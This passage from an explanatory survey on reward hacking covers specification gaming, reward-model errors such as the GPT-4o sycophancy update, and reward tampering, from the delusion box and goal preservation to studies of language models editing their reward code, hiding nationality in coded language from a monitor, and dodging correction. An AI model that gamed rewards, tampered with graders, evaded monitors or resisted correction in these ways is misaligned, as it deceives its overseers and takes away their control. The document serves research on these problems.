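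He also predicted that ruling out one extreme solution would usually lead to another. Suppose the cauldron robot's utility rises with the amount of water, and it floods the building. Its makers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other robots to carry the water. They then change its utility to 1 for at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Pouring four buckets gives a 99.9% chance of success, but the robot can raise this to 99.99% by building helpers that refill the cauldron if something removes the water. Finally, they tell it to accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999. Flooding the room still qualifies, and the robot may choose to do so if any part of its planning favours it, such as a step that minimizes disk use.

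Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a broader problem. A programmer considers some options, finds that the one that scores highest under the utility function U is good, and concludes that an AI maximizing U will do good. But the AI searches a larger set of options, which includes a bad one with a higher U. In 2009, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing sensory data, which he thought would lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would score higher by building a device that encrypts very regular data and then reveals the key, because data that looked random would suddenly become easy to compress.

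An unforeseen maximum is any bad option that the programmer missed, and edge instantiation is the claim that such options will tend to be extreme. Yudkowsky classed both as what Bostrom called *perverse instantiation*, in which an AI satisfies its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of an AI that makes people smile by manipulating their facial muscles.

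In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Wolf-Brenner objected that the word "intention" makes Bostrom's definition too vague. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that it estimated a human player would choose one time in 10,000. Its designers hadn't intended that particular move, but they were happy with it. A better standard is whether people who understood the solution would accept it as what they meant.

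With that change, an output is a case of edge instantiation if it scores near the top, is extreme on some feature, and is something people wouldn't accept as what they meant. To test the claim about patches, developers also have to fix the problem, optimize again and check the new outputs.

### Mistakes by the reward model

A bad output can score well because the reward model generalized wrongly from the raters' sound judgements, or because the raters' judgements were flawed and the model learned them correctly. Developers can often tell which by showing the output to the original raters. If the raters dislike it, the reward model generalized wrongly.

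Christiano and colleagues saw a mistake of this kind in Pong when they stopped collecting comparisons early and the policy played endless rallies. The rallies were extreme in length and useless for winning. A program that read the game's real score supplied most of the comparisons in these tests, so human error is an unlikely explanation. They didn't report how highly the reward model scored the rallies, but training was pushing the policy towards behaviour that the model scored higher.

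Summaries of Reddit posts provide a clearer case. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies against a reward model fitted to people's choices between summaries. Light optimization produced summaries that people liked more, but heavy optimization produced summaries they liked less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. The heavily optimized summaries were "long, low quality, and full of idiosyncrasies", so they meet all three conditions, but they still gave the rough gist of the post.

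The successful policies also wrote longer summaries than the models they started from. Adjusting for length reduced people's preference for these summaries over human-written ones by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the largest policy. Stiennon and colleagues had limited summaries to fewer than 48 tokens, so length could not grow very far.

It is unclear how much of this preference for length the reward models learned from people. When both summaries in a pair came from the largest trained policy, raters chose the longer one 56% of the time, while two reward models scored it higher 60% and 62% of the time. The reward models may have exaggerated the raters' preference. But individual raters are also inconsistent, which pulls their figure towards 50% even if their underlying preference is as strong as the reward models'.

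### Mistakes copied from raters

In another experiment, people judged a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, where it appeared from the camera's angle to have a grip. This fooled the evaluators, and the reward model learned from their mistaken choices. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

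The robot hand is an unforeseen maximum but a poor example of edge instantiation. People wouldn't accept the behaviour as grasping, but the hand was just in the wrong place, and nothing about its position was obviously extreme. OpenAI also did not report that the robot found a new trick after the fix.

Raters can also apply the wrong standard without being fooled. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarization project in which the raters preferred summaries that copied heavily from the text. The trained model did the same, and the raters considered its summaries good, but the researchers considered them fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their raters, answering their questions in a shared chat room and monitoring their work. Their raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

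The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The model began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". This is similar to what Russell described, because agreeableness increased once the signal constraining it had less weight.

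Users' ratings may have accurately recorded what they liked at that moment. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Part of the mistake was treating immediate approval as a measure of a good answer. OpenAI published no reward scores, but a small group of users who tried the new version of GPT-4o seemed to like it, and its automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

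### A hand-written score for legal answers

The most extreme recent case involves a formula that researchers wrote by hand, which makes it a useful comparison. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy reward depended only on how much an answer looked like a lawyer's work:

$$r = 1.0\,\tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{l} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

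The three terms are the numbers of citations, legal terms and words. Each is measured in standard deviations from the original model's average and limited to 3 in either direction, so the highest possible reward is 6.

During training, the average proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7. Answers grew to the 256-token limit, and most never reached the required last line, "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". On 320 new questions, the share of answers with that line fell from 90% to 11%, and accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. For one contract question, the original model correctly replied "Answer: Yes", while the trained model wrote 203 words about the clause and gave no answer.

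The true reward stayed near zero throughout, which understates the damage. It was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that guesses at random and one that never answers both average zero.

These outputs were extremely long, and nobody would accept them as answers. But their reward of 1.7 was far below the maximum of 6, so the policy had not found the output that the formula scores highest. Length wasn't the main source of its gains either, since the formula's weights made the 86 extra words in an average answer worth only about 0.4 points. A feature with a small weight can still do a lot of damage if it displaces something the formula leaves out.

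Sahoo and Shenk couldn't tell whether the model had learned to give noncommittal answers or had run out of space, and they ran the experiment only once. Their score for flagging answers that only looked lawyerly also became useless, because it depended mostly on length and ended up near its maximum for almost every answer.

Their proposed repairs show how hard it is to patch such a formula. A small bonus for correct answers would reward adding the right answer to a long text. But a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, while the trained model's outputs averaged about 1.0 in the second half of training. The bonus would have to exceed about 2 before a short correct answer could compete. Rewarding only plausibly formatted citations wouldn't have helped either, because all 12 case names they extracted from the trained model's answers passed their format check. They suggested checking citations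 against a database, asking for the answer first and limiting the reward for length, but tested none of these changes.

### Exploitable errors in current reward models

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models for errors that a policy might exploit. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, contains 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. The flaws follow 13 patterns, such as citing fake authorities, removing necessary caveats or answering a slightly different question. For 784 of the pairs, lawyers wrote or revised the good answer, and a language model rewrote it to introduce a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

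The eight reward models scored the good answer higher between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time on average, but five of them did worse on at least one pattern than the 50% expected from random guessing. The lowest figure was 21.4%, for a model that usually preferred answers without the necessary caveats. The largest model did worse overall than one with 3 billion parameters.

The flawed answers were written on request and were not longer than the good ones, so these results are evidence of exploitable errors, not of edge instantiation. They also don't show whether the mistake was the reward model's or the raters'. Ordinary raters might also prefer a confident answer without caveats, in which case the reward model has learned their preference correctly.

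Liu and colleagues then tried to repair the models without retraining them. A reward model of this kind calculates its score as r = w · h, where h is the network's internal representation of an answer, a long list of numbers, and w is a list of weights. For each model, they chose the three or four legal patterns on which it did worst. They took pairs in which it had preferred the flawed answer, and averaged the difference in h between the flawed and good answers. This gave a direction v for each pattern. They then subtracted the part of w that lay along these directions:

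$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w, \qquad w_{\text{new}} \cdot v = (1-\alpha)\, w \cdot v$$

Here P projects a vector onto the span of the directions. With α = 1, moving an answer along v no longer affects its score. Liu and colleagues chose values of α between 1.1 and 2.5, which reverse the effect. At α = 2.5, moving an answer along v lowers its score one and a half times as much as the same move raised it before the repair.

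| Reward model | Average before repair | Lowest pattern before repair | Targeted patterns, before and after | Other patterns, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% | 53.2% → 85.5% | 73.1% → 77.5% |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% | 58.9% → 78.9% | 74.2% → 75.4% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% | 46.5% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 84.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% | 75.1% → 92.4% | 85.5% → 86.5% |
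| RM-Mistral, 7B | 71.0% | 43.5% | 67.9% → 90.3% | 72.3% → 76.5% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% | 57.5% → 87.0% | 75.7% → 76.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | 84.1% | 60.9% | 65.9% → 84.4% | 91.2% → 89.6% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 79.9% | 61.4% | 73.2% → 88.4% | 82.8% → 80.9% |

Every model improved on the patterns the repair targeted. Liu and colleagues give the average gain as 21.1 percentage points, although their figures for individual models average about 24. Their results show small declines on the other patterns in three of the eight models, although they write that all eight improved. In two of those three, accuracy on answers whose polished style hides a flaw fell by almost 5 points.

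These results mostly favor the repair, but they don't show whether it would last. Liu and colleagues didn't train any policies against the repaired models, so nobody knows whether optimization would find new errors, as Yudkowsky's claim about patches predicts. In the closest evidence, Wolf and colleagues' four rounds of refitting reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Wang and colleagues consider isolated patches insufficient because a policy can exploit whatever else the score fails to capture.

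### Why most cases are mild

None of these outputs is as strange as a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces. One reason is the KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to ordinary text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as a guard against exploitation of the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues used it to keep summaries similar to those the reward model had seen, and to stop the policy from always writing the same kind of summary.

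A short calculation shows how strong this limit can be. Suppose that a fraction p of the original policy's outputs are of some unusual kind, and that the trained policy produces only that kind. The KL divergence is then at least

$$\mathrm{KL} \;\ge\; \log\frac{1}{p}$$

With 10 nats of divergence, the outputs must be of a kind that the original policy produced at least once in about 22,000 tries. An output that it would produce once in 10³⁰ tries would require 69 nats. (A policy can produce such outputs occasionally at a much lower cost, which is why heavy-tailed errors are dangerous.)

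The training algorithm can also slow a policy's movement away from its starting point, even without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement learning experiments, but their algorithm, PPO, limited the size of each update. Staying near ordinary text doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Sahoo and Shenk used a KL penalty, but a long legal discussion without a conclusion is still quite ordinary text.

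Learned scores also constrain more features than short formulas do. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a simulated robot's backflip, using quantities such as its backward rotation and height. The robot flipped, but much less elegantly than the one trained on human comparisons. A person watching a clip reacts to the whole movement, including features that a programmer wouldn't think to measure. By contrast, Sahoo and Shenk's formula didn't measure whether there was an answer.

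Most of the failures were also easy to see, and developers could correct them by collecting more comparisons, adding visual cues for the evaluators or withdrawing an update. But the known cases include only failures that somebody noticed, and OpenAI's automated evaluations did not detect the flattery in GPT-4o.

Yudkowsky expected the problem to be much less severe in less advanced systems, which have fewer options to search through. He warned that developers would fix these mild cases and wrongly conclude they knew how to handle the problem. Arbital adds that a complicated learned utility function can still have its maximum somewhere nobody foresaw, especially after the AI becomes more capable. The cases so far show that optimizing a learned score can push neglected features to extremes. They come from policies that made limited changes to ordinary behaviour, so they are weak evidence about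 what a much wider search would find.

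## Tampering with the source of reward

Sahoo and Shenk's policy earned its reward by writing long legal prose that never answered the question, but it did not change the formula that scored it. A policy might also raise its score by changing whatever produces it. People call both "reward hacking", so Everitt and Hutter (2019) separate them in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. *Specification gaming*, which they call reward gaming, exploits a mistake in how the reward is calculated, while *reward tampering* changes the calculation or its inputs.

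A more accurate reward function remedies gaming but not tampering. Even if the function describes exactly what the user wants, an agent may get more reward by replacing it.

### Self-delusion

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) studies the problem with a hypothetical device called the delusion box. It sits between the agent and the world, and the agent can program it to replace incoming observations with any others. The agents are versions of AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which considers every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run AIXI, so the results concern perfect maximizers.

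The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of what it observes. It can therefore program the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it gives probability p to the existence of such a box, and expects an average reward of r̄ if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), because the reward can't exceed 1 even in a world without a box. The agent will use the box, at the latest, when

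$$p \;>\; \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent has to be 67% sure that the box exists, and this rises to 91% if honest work earns 0.9. The agent can reach either level of confidence by exploring.

Two other agents also use the box. One has a goal that depends only on its observations, so it programs the box to show the goal achieved. The other gets utility from predicting its observations correctly, so it uses the box to feed itself observations that are easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

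An agent that has seized control of its reward may still act to protect itself. Once it receives the maximum reward at every step, the remaining threat is that something changes or deletes its program. Ring and Orseau argued, from a simple special case, that a reinforcement-learning agent in this position would behave like one whose only task is to survive.

### Goal preservation

A second classical argument seems to point the other way. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that an agent has reason to protect its utility function, because its goal is more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues it. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. There are exceptions, such as a system so poor that it accepts payment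 to promote a marketer's products, but even then it judges the change by its existing goals.

Hibbard gave a mathematical version of the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent modifies itself only if the change strictly increases its expected value, and he proved that the agent will never modify itself. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out what such a result requires. They imagined a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

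Suppose playing chess earns an average of 0.5 per step. An agent that evaluates the future with the utility function it will have then expects to earn 1 per step after changing its function, so it makes the change. An agent that uses its current function expects that it would stop trying to win after the change, so it keeps its current function. A third design uses the current function but ignores how a modification would alter its later actions, and it may change its own goals carelessly. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent both anticipates the consequences of a modification and evaluates them by its current utility function.

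This is consistent with Ring and Orseau. The chess agent's current utility function returns whatever reward the agent receives. The agent could protect that function perfectly and still take control of the reward signal, since a forged reward of 1 counts as much as an earned one. Ring and Orseau made this point about the Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is useful but would still use the delusion box. Goal preservation therefore helps only if the goal concerns something other than the signal, as in the examples in Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, where utilities depend on the agent's model of the world.

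### Three kinds of tampering

Everitt and Hutter distinguish three ways to tamper and illustrate each with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks.

*Reward function tampering* changes the rule that computes the reward. In one version of the grid, two squares hold the weights for diamonds and rocks, initially +1 and −1, and stepping on a square flips the sign of its weight. One diamond and two rocks in the goal area normally earn −1, but they earn 3 after the agent flips the weight for rocks.

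*Input tampering* feeds the reward function false information without changing the function itself. For example, the agent might tape a picture of a diamond in front of the camera that the reward function relies on. Everitt and Hutter also classify the case of OpenAI's robot hand, which only appeared to grasp an object, as input tampering. That case borders on gaming, because the robot did nothing to the camera and only moved to a place where an accurate picture was misleading.

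*Feedback tampering* changes the data that a reward model learns from. In one of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical cases, an AI runs a city according to preferences that residents submit online, and discovers that it can submit preferences too. In another, a robot can collect rocks more easily than diamonds, so it asks its user a leading question to get the answer "rocks". Everitt and Hutter list another case as "possibly real", in which a social network gradually changes its users until they like what it shows them.

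A hand-written utility function has no training data, so feedback tampering exists only for learned objectives. If developers fit a reward model once and then freeze it, nothing the policy does later can change the comparisons the model was trained on. But developers often keep collecting comparisons during training, as they did for Pong, which gives the policy a chance to influence the people who make them.

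### The expert and the fool

Everitt and Hutter calculate the incentive in a simplified version of the grid. The user wants diamonds. An expert has just told the agent this, and the agent has two actions left. Trying to collect a diamond works 25% of the time, and trying to collect a rock always works. The agent can also visit a fool, who says "rock" whatever the user wants. A naive reward model treats the most recent feedback as correct and gives a reward of 1 for each item that matches it.

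If the agent tries for a diamond twice, its expected reward is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it visits the fool, it earns nothing for that action, but the reward model now rewards rocks, so the agent then collects a rock and earns 1. A reinforcement-learning agent that can predict this will visit the fool, and the user will get a rock. The only fault is in the reward model's training data, since its code is unchanged and it correctly recognizes the rock.

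The advantage of tampering depends on how many actions are left. With n actions, trying for diamonds earns 0.25n on average, while visiting the fool and then collecting rocks earns n − 1. The visit isn't worth making with one action left, but with ten it raises the expected reward from 2.5 to 9.

Goal preservation makes this problem worse. Everitt and Hutter describe a version in which the expert and the fool both chase the agent to give it feedback. An agent that evaluates the future by its current reward model, and foresees that feedback would change its later behaviour, runs away from both. It protects its current objective even if that objective is wrong. This might usefully protect a finished utility function against accidents, but it prevents people from correcting mistakes in a learned objective.

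One remedy is to have the agent plan as if its current reward model will never change. It then gains nothing by visiting the fool, because rocks are worth nothing under the current feedback, which rewards diamonds. It also has no reason to run from the expert. But it has no reason to keep correction possible either. Everitt and Hutter imagine such an agent starting a diamond-making process that nobody can stop, even though it can predict that the user will want only a million diamonds.

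Another remedy is to have the agent treat feedback as evidence about what the user wants. It can then ignore the fool, whose answer is always the same. This works only if the designers correctly specify how reliable each source is. An agent that considers the expert and the fool equally credible may consult both and average their answers.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed having people evaluate an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes, so that an action that corrupts the feedback doesn't get credit for the higher score. They showed that, for a natural class of corruptions, this removes the incentive to tamper from both individual updates and the final policy. They also tested the method in complex 3D environments.

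All these analyses are about incentives, which Everitt and Hutter used to predict what agents would do as their capabilities grow. They acknowledged that actual behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and chance. An incentive to visit the fool has no effect on a policy that has never done so and can't predict what would happen if it did.

### Gaming and tampering in language models

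Most reported reward hacking in language models is gaming. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes language-model judges that accept a stray punctuation mark, or a bare claim to be correct, as a correct answer. Policies trained against one of these judges can learn to produce such strings instead of solving the problem, without changing the judge itself.

A flaw in a judge doesn't guarantee that a policy will exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* cites a judge that failed many tests for such flaws but was never exploited in training, although policies did exploit a more accurate judge that developers had made from it. A common training method also reinforces exploits much more strongly on hard problems, where fewer honest answers earn a reward. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average score of a group of answers from that answer's score, then dividing by the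 standard deviation. If an exploit is the only one of eight answers to earn a reward, its advantage is about 2.6. If six honest answers also earn one, its advantage is about 0.4. The same arithmetic applies to tampering.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models on text versions of older safety games. In one game, which allows input tampering, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes and earns reward for those that look watered, but it can alter its own view so that they all look watered. The researchers told the models the available actions but not the goal, and did not train them on the game.

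| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

The hidden reward measures the watering itself. Three of the models have a gap between their observed and hidden rewards, which is consistent with tampering. The game is designed to make tampering possible, but nobody prompted the models to do it. Their observed rewards are far below the maximum, so they didn't exploit the opportunity fully, and the scores don't establish that any model understood what it was doing. In another of the games, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high safety score for not resisting interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect.

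*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), a study from Anthropic, tested for a more direct kind of tampering. The researchers trained language models on a series of increasingly serious forms of gaming, beginning with flattery. They then gave the models a task they had not been trained on, in which they could edit the code that calculated their reward. The models edited it in far less than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Nobody asked them to, but the researchers had deliberately trained the milder behaviour and left the code accessible. The result is evidence that learned gaming can extend to reward function tampering, though it rarely did in these models.

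Training that rewards tampering can make it much more common. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports on four games with built-in loopholes, one of which exposes a field containing the model's score. The other three involve behaving safely only in test-like situations, copying text to improve an automatic metric, and overclaiming that an answer is correct. Reinforcement learning often taught models to exploit these loopholes without being told to. The models' ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer who monitored only that would have missed the problem. Student models also picked up the exploits from training on a capable teacher's outputs, but in several cases exploits learned by reinforcement were harder to remove than those learned from a teacher.

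In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which leading models exploited the evaluation infrastructure or visible test cases instead of completing their tasks. Interfering with the infrastructure can be tampering, but fitting an answer to visible tests is gaming. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that these are examples from particular tasks, not estimates of how often models behave this way.

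Another worry is that a policy that learns to exploit one loophole will also misbehave elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites several studies, including MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), suggesting that this can happen, with effects that include deception. The ICML paper found that exploits transferred in "structured but limited ways", so how far they spread probably depends on what the model learns and how.

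### Access and knowledge of the scoring process

Tampering requires access to something that affects the score. A policy that only answers questions cannot edit a reward model on another server. Language models that run code and manage files have more opportunities to tamper, particularly if the program that grades their work is on the same machine. Developers can isolate the grader, but Everitt and Hutter doubted that this would keep working as agents became more capable. Isolation also does little against feedback tampering, because people must see a policy's behaviour to judge it.

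One way a policy with access to the source of its reward can learn to tamper with it is by accident. If the policy happens to tamper during training and gets a higher score, the update makes the same action more likely. Even an accident that happens once in 10,000 attempts will happen about 100 times in a million attempts. The policy could learn the action as a habit, with no representation of what a score is.

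A policy is much less likely to discover by accident a plan whose steps increase reward only when combined, such as finding the grader, changing it and hiding the change. To carry out such a plan at the first opportunity, it must already represent how its work is scored and predict how its actions would change the score. Ring and Orseau's agents have this knowledge by construction, because they learn a complete model of their environment and search it for the highest reward. A language model may have learned a lot about reward models from its training text, but it would also have to use that knowledge to choose its actions.

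## Scores on outputs and utilities over states of the world

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent uses the delusion box, a device that lets it alter its own observations, because its reward is part of what it observes. An agent's incentives therefore depend on what its objective takes as input.

### From world histories to single answers

A classical utility function takes a whole history of the world as input, so anything an action causes can affect the utility. A chat reward model takes only a prompt and an answer, so its score doesn't depend on what happens when somebody acts on the answer. Several designs fall between these two.

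A utility function over observations takes as input only what the agent's sensors report. With Hibbard's model-based utility functions, the agent infers a model of its environment from its observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. Forging an observation doesn't help the agent, because an accurate model includes the forgery. But designers can't know in advance how a learned model will represent a customer or a sale, so they have to write a description and rely on the agent to find the matching part of its model. Hibbard acknowledged that this builds in assumptions about the environment and wouldn't work in every environment.

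Christiano's approval-directed agent scores actions. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines the score V(a) as how good the human operator would, on reflection, consider the action *a*. A formal definition of V would have to specify who the operator is and what counts as reflection. According to Arbital, Christiano uses the term *act-based* agents for a wider family that includes systems that imitate their users. All of them serve what users want done in the short term.

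Suppose a shop owner asks an AI system to "raise our sales", and it has four plans. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Actual sales | Sales on the dashboard | Owner's approval on reflection | Rater's score for the written plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite unclear product pages | +5% | +5% | 8 | 6 |
| Add a hidden subscription to each order | +20% | +20% | 1 | 3 |
| Edit the figures on the dashboard | 0% | +50% | 0 | 1 |
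| Run a polished campaign aimed at the wrong customers | 0% | 0% | 4 | 9 |

A utility function that counts sales over the history of the world ranks the hidden subscription highest. It includes the customers' losses only if somebody thought to add them. A utility function over observations ranks editing the dashboard highest. A model-based one ranks the subscription highest, as long as the agent has matched "sales" to purchases rather than to the dashboard figures. The approval-directed agent rewrites the product pages. A reward model fitted to hurried raters scores the campaign highest, even though the campaign sells nothing.

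An agent with a utility function also scores actions, by their expected utility, but it forecasts the consequences itself. It will choose a plan even if nobody else understands why it works. Under approval or a chat reward model, a person forecasts the consequences when judging the action, so consequences the person didn't foresee don't raise the action's score.

### Rewarding the answer and nothing after it

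Scores on outputs therefore seem safer than utilities over states of the world. If training rewards only the answer, the policy gains nothing by changing tomorrow's sales figures or tomorrow's grader. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this with causal diagrams. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if a causal path runs from its action through that variable to something in its objective. When the objective is the total reward for an episode, such paths run from the first action through every later state and reward, but when it is only the current step's reward, none extends beyond that step. The agent still has an incentive to control the current score, for example by misleading the rater.

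One objection is that raters judge expected consequences. A rater who compares two sales plans will usually prefer the one that seems likely to sell more, and Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier findings that human feedback often contains such foresight. The future therefore affects the score only as the rater imagines it. This protects against plans whose benefits the rater can't see, but not against those whose harms the rater misses, such as flattering advice that leads to a bad decision. Some researchers have proposed showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge. That could expose bad advice, but it would also create an incentive for the policy to steer the outcome.

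A second objection is that many AI systems no longer just answer questions. Developers train agents on long tasks and score the results, such as whether a program passes its tests, so the reward depends on the state of an environment after many actions. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to make a profit using a computer and discovers that it can earn money by sending ransomware. A monitor that scans outgoing code catches the ransomware. If developers then penalize the agent whenever the monitor raises an alarm, but keep rewarding profit, the agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the monitor misses it.

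A model whose training scored only single answers can still end up optimizing an outcome during use, without further training, if its user keeps reporting that outcome. *LCO* (2026) tested language models that repeatedly revised a tweet to increase engagement. Without safeguards, the tweets became more toxic in 50% to 80% of runs, depending on the model. The lower figure is weak evidence, because random drift would also raise toxicity about half the time, but 80% is well above that.

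### Keeping approval local

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, designed it to train agents on long tasks without rewarding them for results they bring about later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s, a) \;=\; r^{I}(s, a) + r^{A}(s, a)$$

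Here *s* is the current state, r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results. RLHF on single chat answers already works much like this, and MONA extends the idea to multi-step tasks.

The researchers tested MONA in three settings, two of which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which made bad code score well. MONA used the same rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit for the later success of the code. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward, but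 its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that there would be something to improve, and they thought this affected what it learned.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 favourably, but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little disposable income. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never raised an alarm. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible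 without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application hardly affected its decisions.

Pressure from the monitor probably didn't cause the coded language. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the results were almost the same. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

The third setting was a small grid where an agent was meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block entering the hole, but the agent can obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both in. Each block adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so the trick raises the total reward even if it takes dozens of extra steps. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) uses the original team's published data to report that ordinary reinforcement learning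 led to the trick in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none.

In these grid experiments, the approval came from a policy already known to behave well. Heath replaced that policy with classifiers trained to recognize good and bad behaviour. With the best classifier, the agent also did not cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original version. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so Heath's agents may not have learned enough to cheat.

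How the overseer forms its approval affects whether the model learns to send hidden signals. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the rewritten application. The coded language came back because the rewriting step again earned credit for a real outcome. Asking a prediction market could cause the same problem, since traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the rewriting without knowing why it worked.

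MONA's main drawback is that an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder, would have been hard to learn this way. MONA can still improve on imitation. If approval equals the return an expert would get by taking over after the action, the best policy under MONA does at least as well as the expert. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected test results, and an agent may still find a longer trick whose first step happens to look good. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on then-current systems, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. Under MONA, the shop owner's agent would earn credit for steps that the owner expects to help, and none for the quarter's revenue.

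### Objectives that score only outcomes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied what happens when an objective depends only on results. They call a reward function *consequentialist* if its input is an outcome *o*, regardless of the actions that produced it. A *deontological* objective evaluates the actions themselves, as when a system learns to imitate people.

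In their model, a designer has a true reward r*, with values between −1 and 1, and gives the agent a proxy r̂. The agent knows the true environment ρ*, which gives the probability of each outcome under each policy, and follows the policy that maximizes the proxy:

$$\hat{\pi} \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{o} \rho^{*}(o \mid \pi)\, \hat{r}(o)$$

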